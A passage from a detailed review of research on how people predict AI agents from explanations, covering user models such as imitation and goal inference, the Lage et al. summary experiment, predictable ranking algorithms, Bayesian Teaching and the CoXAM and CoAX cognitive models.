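The effect was weaker when each column was a class. The correlation between alignment and average accuracy was 0.86 for the dinosaurs (p = 0.027) but only 0.59 for the blank cells (p = 0.221), with six levels of alignment in each case. Sucholutsky and colleagues think people don't expect classes to form columns. Many participants didn't copy the nearest example, and several filled the grid with a tiling pattern.

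So even a teacher who shares the student's features can fail if its model of how the student extrapolates is wrong. The same can happen in the corridor example, where the two users shared their features but could still be misled by each other's summaries.

Dealing with features first still has a practical advantage, because a difference in features can look like a difference in method. Suppose a program tests gridworld users only for rules about colour. Someone who copies the nearest arrow and someone who thinks the agent is heading for the centre would both seem to answer inconsistently, although the first imitates and the second infers a goal. The program couldn't determine which kind of summary each person needed until it took position into account.

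### One explanation for many users

An explainer often has to write one summary for many people, which gets harder the more their features differ. Sucholutsky and colleagues simulated a teacher who knew how every student in a class represented the items. The teacher tried 100 random sets of examples and showed everyone the set with the best average result. Accuracy was high with one student, but fell quickly as the class grew larger and more varied, then levelled off.

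An alternative is to prepare several explanations and give each user the most suitable one. In another simulation, the researchers assigned 1,000 students to 30 teachers whose accuracy and representations varied. The table shows the results for a pool in which they sampled students and teachers independently.

| How the researchers assigned students | Average accuracy | Accuracy of the top 10% of students |
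|---|---|---|
| At random | 33% | 52% |
| Everyone to the most accurate teacher | 39% | 57% |
| By alignment and the teacher's accuracy | 39% | 61% |
| Best assignment, found by exhaustive search | 49% | 71% |

Taking alignment into account helped the most successful students but did not raise the average. The best possible assignment was ten percentage points better, but the researchers' estimates of how well each pair would do were too rough to find it. An explainer choosing among several ready-made summaries would face the same difficulty, and would first have to learn which features each person uses.

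### Rules that people can and cannot predict

The experiments with grids control how people's features differ from the teacher's, whereas Popowski et al. let people work out for themselves which features mattered. Participants studied a feed of political posts from Twitter/X ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Each participant saw six highly ranked and six low-ranked posts, and could ask for more. They then practised on ten pairs of posts, predicting which post the algorithm would rank higher and finding out whether they were right. Finally, they predicted the order of 30 more pairs without feedback.

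Popowski et al. argue that people can predict an algorithm if and only if it is available, compact and aligned. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes easily to mind, compact if people can think of it as a single idea, and aligned if it applies that idea the same way the person would. The table gives some of the algorithms they used.

| Posts rank higher if they have | Available? | Compact? | Aligned? |
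|---|---|---|---|
| more likes | yes | yes | yes |
| more severe toxicity, according to a machine-learning classifier | yes | yes | yes |
| more commas relative to other punctuation | no | yes | yes |
| a higher value of (likes − 20 × retweets) ÷ views | yes | no | yes |
| more likes, but with some posts' ranks randomly swapped | yes | yes | no |

Participants predicted an average of 85% of pairs correctly for the five algorithms that met all three criteria, and 54% for the other 20. Guessing would have given 50%. The lowest average for an algorithm that met all three criteria was 79.6%, and the highest for any other was 61.6%. Of the 133 people who described their algorithm completely or almost correctly, 125 had one that met all three criteria.

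The most direct evidence about features comes from comparing the algorithms that rank posts by likes and by commas. Both put posts with a higher count first, so someone who has noticed the right feature needs the same simple inference in both cases. People predicted the ranking by likes better than any other, but most had no idea that commas mattered, and accuracy for that ranking was close to chance. The toxicity classifier is far more complicated than a comma count, but people could predict it because they notice toxicity.

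People also relied on features that had no effect, much as the gridworld participants relied on position. Among those whose algorithm didn't use engagement features such as likes and views, 44% thought it did. Among those whose algorithm didn't use posting time or political leaning, 19% thought posting time mattered and 17% thought political leaning did. Feedback didn't always correct these mistakes. More than 50 participants described adding features to their theory when practice questions proved it wrong. One started with posting time, then added engagement and political content.

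The study supports the importance of noticeable features more strongly than it supports the exact theory. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which criteria, and some combinations required rules that nobody would use in practice. They made several algorithms unaligned by adding random noise, which would make any algorithm harder to predict. In an earlier version of the experiment, algorithms that were both available and aligned also had a significant advantage, apparently because people could partly predict a ranking by likes divided by views. The later version left that algorithm out and found a significant effect only for the combination of all three criteria.

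Some people predicted well despite a wrong mental model because the features they used happened to correlate with the ones the algorithm used. In the pairs that Popowski et al. used, ranking posts by replies, retweets or views always gave the same order as ranking them by likes, so confusing these measures did not reduce people's accuracy. Two participants whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns were almost always right because they ranked 15- to 17-day-old posts lower. An explainer therefore needs to correct only the differences in features that lead to different predictions in situations the user will meet, which may not be the situations in the test.

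### Changing the user, the explanation or the system

When the difference does matter, an explainer can teach users new features, translate the explanation into features they already have, or ask the designers to build the system on those features. The studies described here suggest when each is likely to work, but none compares all three on the same task.

Teaching users a feature reduces what is hidden from them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to do this in chess, using AlphaZero, a program that learned to play far better than people by playing against itself. The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal representations for concepts that human games lacked, and kept those they could teach to another AI system. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated the concepts, along with some of the lines of play AlphaZero had considered. All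 four did better afterwards.

Grandmasters already have a large vocabulary for describing chess positions, so their success is a poor guide to how easily a patient would learn an unfamiliar combination of biomarkers. Teaching also takes time, which is easier to justify for a few experts than for everyone who uses a social media feed. And people may need to stop using one feature as well as learn a new one. Lage and colleagues told their gridworld participants that only colour mattered, but this wasn't enough to make all of them ignore the other features.

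Translation changes neither the user nor the system. *Bridging the Gap* (2020) presents a method for explaining an agent's decisions in concepts that the user has specified, even if people can't read the agent's representation of the world. The method can also detect when the user's vocabulary is insufficient for an explanation, in which case the paper proposes using other techniques to find more concepts that people would understand. Without this check, an explainer might force the explanation into the wrong terms.

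Some concepts also span more than one state. *State2Explanation* (2023) gives the example of "rotate wrist", which describes a series of states and actions. A summary could show this concept with short runs but not with separate states.

Translation depends on the agent's behaviour being related to the user's concepts, and some encouraging evidence suggests that it often is. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from the program's neural network, although AlphaZero had never seen a game between people. But a concept can be recoverable from the network without much influencing its moves. The later work with grandmasters also found concepts that were absent from human games, and translating these into existing chess terms would probably lose part of their meaning.

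Even an accurate translation into familiar features may be too complicated to use. People couldn't predict a ranking that combined familiar features, such as likes, retweets and views, in an unfamiliar formula. If an explainer needs five familiar features to express one strange one, the user may understand all five and still be unable to predict the agent. Popowski et al. found that people who named several features rarely explained how the algorithm combined them.

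Designers can avoid translation by building the system on users' features from the start. One approach, which *Bridging the Gap* also mentions, is to make the system base its decisions on concepts that users specify. The system can still be complex, as the toxicity classifier shows, as long as people recognise what it measures and mostly agree with its judgements. Popowski et al. suggest that designers may sometimes do better to replace a concept that a model measures badly with a similar one that it measures well.

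This remedy changes what the agent does, which can make it worse at its task. In the row of five cells, a designer could reward the agent only for visiting cell 3, the one cell that the learner recognises. The teaching risk would fall from 1 to 0, but the agent would stay near the middle and no longer go to the most valuable cell. For a social media feed, designers might accept some loss in performance in return for rankings that people can predict. For an HIV treatment policy, the remedy could mean ignoring a biomarker pattern that makes the treatment work better, so teaching doctors to recognise the pattern would probably be worth the effort.

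## Does the mismatch penalty appear in people?

Choosing a user model carefully is worth the effort only if the wrong choice makes people noticeably less accurate. This can't be determined from the simulations, because the simulated users were programs that followed one method exactly. Lage and colleagues therefore showed two pairs of summaries to people. In the HIV task, the summary built for the method most people used worked better. In the gridworld, which summary people saw made no difference, even among those who said they had inferred the agent's goal.

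### An experiment with 147 people

The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw one summary of either the HIV agent or the gridworld agent, built for either imitation or goal inference. Lage and colleagues left out PAC-MAN because they thought people would bring more expectations to it. For the same reason, they disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the biomarkers. They also expected people to use goal inference less in the HIV task, where it is harder to work out what each action leads to.

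Participants practised on three predictions, then made nine more with the summary still on the screen. They could earn a bonus of up to $1 on these nine, on top of the basic $1.50. One researcher then read each person's description of how they had decided and labelled it imitation, goal inference or neither, and a second researcher checked the labels.

The table compares people's average accuracy with that of the two simulated users on the same nine states.

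| Task | Summary built for | Simulated imitating user | Simulated goal-inferring user | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV simulator | imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV simulator | goal inference | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Gridworld | imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Gridworld | goal inference | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described imitating and only one described inferring a goal. The imitation summary worked better, as expected from this split if people behave like the simulated users. The 37 people who saw it were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for the 35 who saw the goal-inference summary (p < 0.001), a difference of about one correct prediction out of nine.

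The simulated imitating user made three more correct predictions out of nine with the same change of summary. People who saw the goal-inference summary did as well as this simulated user, so the difference is that people gained little from the summary that suited them.

Random guessing would have given 25% accuracy, so even the less suitable summary probably taught people something. We can't tell how much, because every group in the experiment saw a summary.

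In the gridworld, 27% of participants described inferring a goal and 15% described imitating. The rest of the descriptions were too vague to label. Accuracy was 38% with the imitation summary and 37% with the goal-inference summary, compared with 20% for guessing. Lage and colleagues report a two-tailed p-value of 0.24 for the difference between the summaries. Their test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.49 for groups of 36 and 39 people, but the difference isn't significant either way.

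This tie is weak evidence against the mismatch penalty, because the participants used different methods. Based on the simulated accuracies, a group in which 46% of people inferred goals and the rest imitated would score 52% with either summary, because the goal-inferring users' gains from one summary would offset the imitating users' losses. Testing the penalty requires looking at people who used the same method.

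### The people who inferred goals

Gridworld participants who described inferring a goal were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who described imitating (p < 0.001). In the simulations, goal inference also worked better for this task. But the goal-inferring participants did no better with the summary built for goal inference than with the one built for imitation, whereas the simulated goal-inferring user got all nine predictions right with the goal-inference summary and only two with the imitation summary.

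This is the clearest conflict between the simulations and the experiment, but it rests on 20 people. According to the paper's appendix, 12 of them had seen the goal-inference summary and eight the imitation summary. Lage and colleagues don't report each group's accuracy. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 24 points in each direction. With that margin, a 78-point penalty, as in the simulation, would have been obvious, but a 12-point penalty, like the one in the HIV task, could easily have gone unnoticed.

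The people who saw the imitation summary probably did better than the simulated user because they inferred goals more flexibly. The simulated user matches how often the agent in the summary meets each colour, which makes sense when the summary shows the agent's paths. In the imitation summary, however, the explainer picked the tiles one by one, so the colour frequencies reflect the explainer's choices more than the agent's goal.

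A person can ignore those frequencies and look at where the arrows lead. One participant who saw the imitation summary wrote that the agent "tries to get to blue in as few moves as possible". Seven of the eight goal-inferring participants who saw this summary either mentioned blue or ranked the colours. Once they knew the goal, they could plan a route from any tile, regardless of which examples had revealed it. The large simulated penalty may therefore come mostly from one program for inferring goals.

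The imitating participants did not behave like their simulated counterpart either. The appendix labels 14 people as imitating, and ten of them had seen the imitation summary. The accuracy figure covers only 11 people. If those 11 were among the 14, at least seven had seen the summary meant for their method, and the simulated accuracies imply that the group should have averaged 54% or more. They averaged 27%, possibly because many of them compared tiles by position or by the direction of nearby arrows, as described earlier.

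The gap between 66% and 27% also doesn't prove that people would predict better if they switched to goal inference. Participants described their method only after making their predictions, so the method label may partly reflect how well they had done. Someone who looked for a goal but never noticed that the agent heads for blue tiles might have written that they guessed.

The researchers were also cautious with their labels. They classified "I followed the behavior of the closest tile" as unclear because the participant first said they had no idea. In total, they classified 41 of the 75 descriptions as unclear. Some of these participants may have imitated or inferred goals without describing it well, but the comparison excludes their accuracy.

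### What else could explain the HIV result

The HIV result is statistically strong, but it comes from one summary of each kind. Having 72 participants makes it unlikely that one group happened to contain better predictors. The result doesn't show that other imitation summaries would also beat other goal-inference summaries, because this imitation summary might have been unusually clear, or this goal-inference summary unusually confusing.

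The two summaries also differed in the charts they showed. The imitation summary showed charts of 12 separate patients, while the goal-inference summary showed four runs of three consecutive states. Successive states of one patient are likely to be similar, so the 12 charts in the goal-inference summary probably covered fewer distinct conditions. The layout could also have mattered, because participants had to read those charts in groups instead of individually.

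More varied examples help a summary suit an imitating user, so this doesn't contradict the theory. But the explainer may not have needed a user model, because twelve separate patients chosen only to differ from one another might have worked just as well. Testing this would have required a third summary chosen that way.

The nine test states also exaggerate the penalty. Lage and colleagues wanted states on which the matched summary clearly beat the mismatched one in simulation, as it did across all the unseen states, and on which the agent took each action about equally often. For the simulated imitating user, the difference between the two HIV summaries was 34 percentage points on the test states but only 13 across all unseen states. If people's penalty shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from 12 points to about five.

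Like the choice of summaries, the choice of states made an effect easier to detect, but it makes 12 points a poor estimate of how much a mismatch would lower people's accuracy in everyday use. The experiment also provides no evidence on the opposite mistake in the HIV task, giving an imitation summary to someone who infers goals, because only one participant described using goal inference. The simulated penalty for that mistake was larger, at 45 points on the test states.

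The HIV result is therefore evidence that the choice between two accurate summaries can affect how well people predict an agent, in the direction expected from the method they use. It is weaker evidence that a mismatch between methods caused the difference. The driving study by Huang and colleagues doesn't strengthen the evidence for a mismatch, because it compared different versions of goal inference and didn't sort people by method.

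### Choosing examples with a simulated viewer

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used a user model to predict how helpful each set of examples would be, then checked whether people's accuracy followed those predictions. The AI system was ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs. Participants saw a photograph and two possible categories, and predicted which category the AI had chosen.

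In one case, the photograph showed a barn but the AI classified it as a flagpole. The explanation consisted of four other photographs, two of barns and two of flagpoles. Bayesian Teaching is a form of machine teaching in which the explainer calculates how probable the correct conclusion would be for a user who had seen a given set of examples. Here, the correct conclusion is "flagpole", because the user has to predict the AI's answer, even when it is wrong. The score of a set of examples is

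score = f(d | AI's category) ÷ [f(d | AI's category) + f(d | other category)]

where f(d | category) measures how well the new photograph d fits with the two examples from that category. If the barn photograph fits the two flagpole examples four times as well as the two barn examples, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Swapping the examples for others can raise or lower it.

The user model that calculates f is almost a copy of the AI. It uses the same network to extract features from the photographs, then measures how well they fit together. Yang and colleagues justify this choice by noting that ResNet-50 is good at reproducing the labels people give to photographs. This user model has no goal to infer and, like the imitating user, relies on similarity to the examples. The explainer is built on the assumption that people's sense of similarity matches the network's measure of it.

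The researchers recruited 656 people and excluded 25 who answered too quickly. The remaining 631 each made 150 predictions, without finding out whether they were right. The AI had classified 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly. There were 15 conditions, which varied in three ways:

- The categories had either their real names or the labels "Category A" and "Category B".
- Participants saw no examples, helpful examples with scores above 0.8, or random examples with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.
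- The photographs appeared with or without saliency maps, which use colour or blurring to show which parts of an image influenced the AI's decision.

About half of the random sets scored below 0.5, so according to the user model, they would push people towards the wrong prediction. If the user model was accurate, people should have done worse with these sets than with high-scoring ones.

When the AI had classified the photograph correctly, people were more likely to predict its answer if the examples had a higher score (p < 0.0001). When the AI was wrong, the score had no detectable relationship with their accuracy (p = 0.89). All the helpful examples combined also had a clear benefit over all the random ones when the AI was right, but no significant benefit when it was wrong (p = 0.08).

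Yang and colleagues conclude that the model can predict which explanations will improve people's accuracy and which will reduce it. Their results support this for the AI's correct answers. For its mistakes, where users most need help, the model could find examples that would mislead a copy of the AI into repeating the error. But these examples didn't lead people to expect the AI to make that error.

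One likely reason is that people have prior knowledge the model lacks. The simulated viewer compares the barn photograph with only four examples, whereas a person who reads the word "barn" can draw on every barn they have seen. Two photographs of flagpoles are unlikely to outweigh that experience. An explainer who models how people learn from examples also needs to model their prior beliefs.

The study's main result was an overall improvement from the full explanation, which combined category names, helpful examples and saliency maps. The table compares the full explanation with category names alone.

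| | Names only (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall accuracy | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Most of this improvement probably came from the saliency maps. Across all conditions, they made people better at predicting the AI's mistakes and worse at predicting its correct answers. The full explanation differed from names alone in the same way. Examples made no significant difference, whether the AI was right (p = 0.11) or wrong (p = 0.49).

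The overall figure also depends on how often the AI was wrong. The full explanation lowered people's accuracy by 6.4 points when the AI was right and raised it by about 11.4 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanation would lower overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 64% of the time. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would fall from about 80% to 75%. The explanation could still be worthwhile if failing to anticipate a mistake is much more harmful than wrongly expecting one.

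### When people expect the AI to agree with them

The starting scores in the first column of the table, 85% and 33%, show that people usually expected the AI to give the correct answer. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection, meaning that people expect an AI system to make the same judgements they would. Someone who recognised every photograph and always projected would score 100% when the AI was right and 0% when it was wrong.

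The pattern was stronger for familiar categories. Seven other people had rated the familiarity of each pair by how confident they were that they could tell its two categories apart. Participants predicted the AI's correct classifications more accurately for familiar pairs than for unfamiliar ones, but predicted its errors less accurately. Saliency maps and examples both weakened this effect. Examples seemed most useful for unfamiliar categories that the AI had classified correctly, perhaps because they helped people form their own opinion.

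However, someone who assumes that an AI is usually right would give the same answers in this experiment as someone who projects. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own, which suggests that they don't only project. Stronger evidence for projection comes from questions with no correct answer.

*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) used such questions in a laboratory experiment. Participants made decisions and predicted the average decisions of GPT-4o, a language model. One problem, used only for predictions, was a dictator game, in which a player decides how to divide money with someone else. On average, participants' predictions were substantially closer to other participants' choices than to GPT-4o's.

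Besides goal inference and imitation, people can predict an AI system by projection, which means using their own judgement about what to do. Someone who relies only on projection will make the same predictions whichever summary they see, so their mismatch penalty is zero. If a third of users do this, the average penalty will be a third smaller than if everyone learned from the summary. For these users, the explainer needs examples in which the agent acts differently from how they would, and may need to point out the difference.

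Some of the gridworld participants may have been projecting. Several whose method the researchers couldn't identify said they had chosen the move that seemed most logical or made the most sense. The HIV task disguised the names of its six biomarkers, which left people with little to project. Projection may therefore be more common outside the laboratory, in situations most people have opinions about, such as how a car should merge.

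People can also project concerns onto an agent while they infer its goals. Observers in *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) watched an agent as it learned to reach an exit. Some inferred that it was trying to get there "as safely as possible". Inferring a goal was the right general method, but the agent's reward didn't include safety. A summary designed for goal inference would correct these observers only if the explainer had considered safety as a possible goal.

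### What later studies add

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment by Lage and colleagues. No later study seems to have measured or assigned people's methods and then compared matched with mismatched explanations, though a few have tested parts of the idea.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether people learn most from the demonstrations that are best for a program that infers goals. They showed 54 people two or three demonstrations in each of three simulated tasks, including the delivery robot that avoids mud. One of three groups saw demonstrations chosen by SCOT to reveal as much as possible about the agent's reward, and the other two saw less informative ones. People then predicted the agent's path on new maps.

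| Information for a goal-inferring program | Share of paths predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.67 |
| Medium | 0.65 |
| Maximum (SCOT) | 0.61 |

The differences were not significant (p = 0.30), but they were in the opposite direction from the user model's predictions. People also tended to rate demonstrations as less informative when the demonstrations revealed more to the program (p = 0.04).

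In a second experiment with 108 people, each person saw five demonstrations per task. Those who saw only highly informative demonstrations got 46% of the hardest tests right, compared with 34% for those who started with easier demonstrations (p = 0.05). They did slightly worse on the easier tests, but not significantly. People did best on tests that resembled the demonstrations they had seen, so Lee and colleagues suggest that some may have been imitating them.

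The researchers also labelled participants' optional comments. Across both experiments, more comments resembled goal inference than imitation. But the researchers didn't report how each type of learner did with each type of demonstration, so the results don't show whether the demonstrations SCOT chose helped the people they were meant for.

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) asked people about their reasoning while they were still learning, before the final tests, so a good final score is less likely to have influenced how they described their method. Of 25 participants who had to explain their answers, 15 mostly described inferring the robot's rewards and two mostly described copying earlier examples. The other eight mostly restated the task, said how confident or confused they were, or gave answers that fitted no category.

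The participants who inferred goals generally predicted the robot's paths best, as in the gridworld. But everyone saw the same demonstrations, which a program had chosen on the assumption that people infer goals. These participants may have done well because the demonstrations suited them, or because goal inference works better for these tasks. Also, only two participants used imitation, which is too few for a useful comparison.

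In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) varied the explanation on a larger scale, giving 340 people one of three explanations of an AI classifier: numerical weights for each attribute, a decision tree, or a mixture of the two. Weights helped most when the AI judged the quality of wine, and the decision tree helped most when it classified mushrooms. The researchers attribute this difference to the wine attributes having a more linear relationship with the AI's answer. The best explanation therefore depended on the system as well as the user. The researchers used a cognitive model to infer which strategies best accounted for people's answers, and didn't assign strategies to people.

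An explanation can change how people reason, so it matters that studies assign or measure that reasoning separately. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), 71% of people who read explanations about objects and rewards used that kind of information when they described the agent. With two other types of explanation, only 21% and 28% of people used the information provided. Most people who saw these types relied heavily on the agent's earlier behaviour, as people without an explanation did.

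Something similar may have happened in the gridworld. Counting the labels in the appendix of Lage and colleagues gives this breakdown:

| Summary shown | Described imitation | Described goal inference | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for imitation (36 people) | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Built for goal inference (39 people) | 4 | 12 | 23 |

Imitation and goal inference were each more common among people who saw the summary built for that approach. Among the 34 people with a clear label, this pattern could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09, Fisher's exact test). If the pattern is real, some users adapted to the summary they received, so a mismatch may sometimes correct itself. Sorting people by what they say afterwards would then give a biased estimate of the penalty, because those who adapted would count as matched.

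A better experiment would identify each person's method on one agent, then randomly give them a matched or mismatched summary of another. It would use several summaries of each kind in the same layout, and test people on randomly chosen states. It would also need more people or more questions per person. When people answer nine questions and get about 40% right, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Detecting a five-point penalty with 80% probability would then take around 170 people per group, more than four times as many as in the original experiment. With 36 questions each, about 43 people per group could be enough if they didn't differ much in ability.

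## Can a user's method be predicted before the explanation is shown?

Lage and colleagues learned how people had read a summary by asking them afterwards, which is too late to help choose the examples. To know in advance, an explainer could try to predict how a group will answer on average or how a particular person will reason. Researchers can now predict average answers fairly well for some simple explanations. They have made much less progress on predicting one person's reasoning, which an explainer needs to do if users differ in their methods.

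### Comparing a saliency map with one's own

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced an AI system's decision. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people interpret such a map by comparing it with the one they would have made themselves. Suppose someone has to guess whether an AI system classified a photograph as a barn or a flagpole, and has some idea which parts of the photograph would matter for each answer. If the map marks a thin vertical strip, it looks more like their own map for "flagpole", so they become more inclined to guess "flagpole".

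The theory expresses this with Bayes' rule:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) × P(c | x) ÷ Σ p(e | c′, x) × P(c′ | x)

Here x is the image, e is the map, c is the category in question, and the sum runs over all the categories on offer. P(c | x) is what the person expects before seeing the map, which tends to be their own answer because of belief projection. The other part, p(e | c, x), is how likely they would be to give this map as the reason for category c:

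p(e | c, x) = λ exp(−λ(1 − sim(e, e_c)))

where e_c is the map the person would draw for category c. The similarity, sim, is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The exponential comes from a law proposed by the psychologist Roger Shepard, that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls off roughly exponentially as the things become less similar. The setting λ controls how quickly it falls.

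With two categories, the formula says that the map multiplies the odds of one category against the other by exp(λ × the difference between the two similarities). Suppose someone thinks "flagpole" has a 20% chance, the map's similarity is 0.9 to their flagpole map and 0.3 to their barn map, and λ is 3. The odds of "flagpole" then rise about sixfold, and its chance becomes 60%. If the map were equally similar to both, the odds would stay the same, however accurately the map described the AI system.

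Yang and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. They used 89 photographs, of which the neural network ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. To measure what people expect without a map, they asked 41 people to choose between two categories for each photograph. Another 46 people made the same choices with a map, and the researchers tested the theory's predictions against their answers. To find out which maps people would give, they asked 65 others to outline the regions for the correct category and 72 to do so for the alternative, then averaged the drawings.

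The results supported all six hypotheses. People without maps expected the AI to be right in 73% of cases. Maps made people about 14 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and slightly less accurate when it was right. The theory reproduced both effects without information about which cases the AI got right. It also predicted people's answers better than three reduced versions. One left out the map (p = 0.006), one measured similarity by adding the differences between pixels (p = 0.02), and one replaced the exponential with a curve that doesn't fall steadily (p = 0.003).

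Yang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual accuracy across images, though they hadn't registered this analysis. Part of the correlation must arise because the theory starts from the answers of the group without maps. The comparison with the version that ignored the map is therefore better evidence that the similarity formula improves the theory's predictions.

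Predictions like these could help an explainer discard bad maps. The maps lowered users' accuracy on 33 of the 89 images, and the researchers report that the theory captured the harmful changes as well as the helpful ones.

However, the predictions were only partly made in advance. For each image, the researchers chose λ using people's answers to the other 88 images, then predicted the answers to the remaining one. This tests the theory on a new image but not on new people. The method also requires dozens of people to draw on every image, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is a barrier to wide use.

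The theory also describes an average person. In the group that outlined the correct category, the researchers excluded 95 of 160 people because their drawings differed too much from the group's average. Many of them may not have been paying attention, but the rule would also exclude a careful person who looks at different parts of a photograph than most people do. An explainer most needs to know about such people, because a map that works for everyone else could mislead them.

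### Seven strategies for rules and weights

Yang and colleagues assume that everyone compares maps in the same way, but Rawshan and colleagues allow for several methods in CoXAM, the cognitive model they used to analyse their experiment on decision trees and numerical weights. To find these methods, they first asked 24 students to think aloud while doing forward and counterfactual simulation of an AI that classified wine or mushrooms. In the counterfactual task, the students had to change one attribute to get a different output. The researchers then programmed seven strategies.

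| Task | Explanation | Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | weights | approximate calculation | multiplies the main attributes by their weights and roughly adds up the results |
| Forward | weights | feature attribution | remembers which way each attribute pushes the answer, and judges by how high or low its value looks |
| Forward | rules | tree traversal | follows the branches, comparing an attribute with a threshold at each one |
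| Counterfactual | weights | inverse calculation | works out how far the total is from changing sign, then divides by one attribute's weight |
| Counterfactual | weights | inverse feature attribution | changes an influential attribute by an amount that feels sufficient |
| Counterfactual | rules | threshold crossing | picks a branch and moves its attribute past the threshold |
| Counterfactual | either | availability | repeats a change from an earlier question |

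CoXAM also includes a rule for choosing among them:

value of a strategy = chance of a correct answer − γ × expected time

A simulated user with a high γ prefers quick strategies even if they are less accurate. A second setting determines how easily the user forgets a weight or threshold, and a third adds noise to the decision. Before the wine and mushroom tasks, the program learned by trial and error on four other datasets which strategies usually work.

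In the simulations, the best strategy for reading weights depended on the task. On wine, feature attribution was right 73% of the time and approximate calculation 48%, probably because the wine attributes have larger values that are hard to add mentally. On mushrooms, approximate calculation did better, by 63% to 53%. An explainer who knew only that someone would see weights couldn't tell which strategy would suit them.

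In the main experiment, which had 340 participants, people predicted 79% of the mushroom cases and 75% of the wine cases correctly with the tree on screen, but 64% of both without it. People who had learned from weights did about equally well with and without them. This suggests that trees are easier than weights to use on screen but harder to remember. The choice of explanation should therefore also depend on whether users will be able to see it when they make their predictions.

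Changing the classifier's output was harder. On the wine data, people succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. People repeated an earlier change in about 43% of the attempts with rules, according to CoXAM's estimates. This strategy is quick but the least accurate of those in CoXAM.

### How well CoXAM fits people's answers

Across 12 combinations of dataset, explanation and visibility, CoXAM's average accuracy in forward simulation closely matched people's (r = 0.91), with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. But Rawshan and colleagues had adjusted three settings for each person to fit all 40 of that person's answers, then compared the simulated answers with those same answers. The match therefore shows that CoXAM can describe how people answered, but not that it could have predicted their answers beforehand.

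The fit to individuals was also looser than the group averages suggest. The researchers measured it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the answers a person chose. Over 40 choices between two options, a model that gave each option a 50% probability would score 27.7. CoXAM scored between 18.9 and 21.5, equivalent to giving each chosen answer a probability of about 58% to 62%. It beat every baseline, but eight of the 14 baseline scores were worse than 27.7.

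A model with more adjustable settings can fit almost any set of answers more closely, so the researchers also report the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each setting. Lower scores are better. Random guessing would score 55.5, and CoXAM scored between 48.8 and 54.1. For people who saw rules about mushrooms, a model that assumed they followed the tree, with occasional lapses, scored better than CoXAM (47.1 against 52.5).

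In counterfactual simulation, CoXAM was better than a baseline at predicting which attribute people would change. The baseline assumed that people chose attributes according to their general importance. The published BIC scores for this task equal twice the negative log-likelihood, so they seem to omit BIC's penalty for each fitted setting. If the penalty counted all three of CoXAM's settings, the baseline would score better in four of the six groups. One setting mainly affects the predicted size of the change, and if the penalty counted only the other two, CoXAM would score slightly better in all six.

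### Explanations that narrow the choice of strategy

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) built a second model for explanations of single predictions and compared two common types. An importance explanation shows how much each attribute mattered to the prediction. An attribution explanation also shows which answer each attribute supported. For instance, it might show that a wine's high alcohol content counted strongly towards "high quality".

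The researchers again began by listening to people think aloud, this time 20 students, and found four strategies:

- **Sensitive features:** learn which few attributes usually matter, then recall earlier cases with similar values, ignoring the explanation.
- **Salient features:** do the same, but with the attributes that the explanation marks as important in the current case.
- **Attribution sum:** decide which answer each important attribute favours, and add up the evidence.
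- **Importance categorisation:** look for cases with a similar pattern of importance scores, ignoring the attribute values themselves.

All except attribution sum are versions of imitation, with different ideas of what makes two cases similar. In CoAX, the influence of an earlier case is

exp(−αd) ÷ √t

where d is its distance from the new case, t is the time since the user saw it, and α controls how quickly influence falls with distance. A case seen four times as long ago has half the influence, and the simulated user eventually forgets it. The simulated imitating user of Lage and colleagues, by contrast, remembers every example perfectly. That is reasonable when the summary stays on the screen, but not when people have to predict from memory.

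Next, Bin Rawshan and colleagues recruited 335 people online to test whether people other than the students would use the same strategies. These participants learned from ten cases in each of two sessions, then predicted an AI classifier's output with and without explanations. The datasets covered wine, forests and people's incomes.

The model assigned the attribution sum strategy to every participant who saw attribution explanations, except those who seemed to answer at random. All the students who saw these explanations had also used it. Strategies varied much more with importance explanations. Depending on the dataset, participants' answers best fitted attribution sum in 37% to 39% of sessions, salient features in 18% to 37%, sensitive features in 22% to 35%, and importance categorisation in 3% to 7%.

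People who used attribution sum with importance explanations were generally the most accurate. Those who relied on sensitive features were generally the least accurate, although the order was different for wine. But the researchers inferred people's strategies from the same answers they used to measure accuracy, so a person who answered inconsistently might have looked like a user of a weaker strategy.

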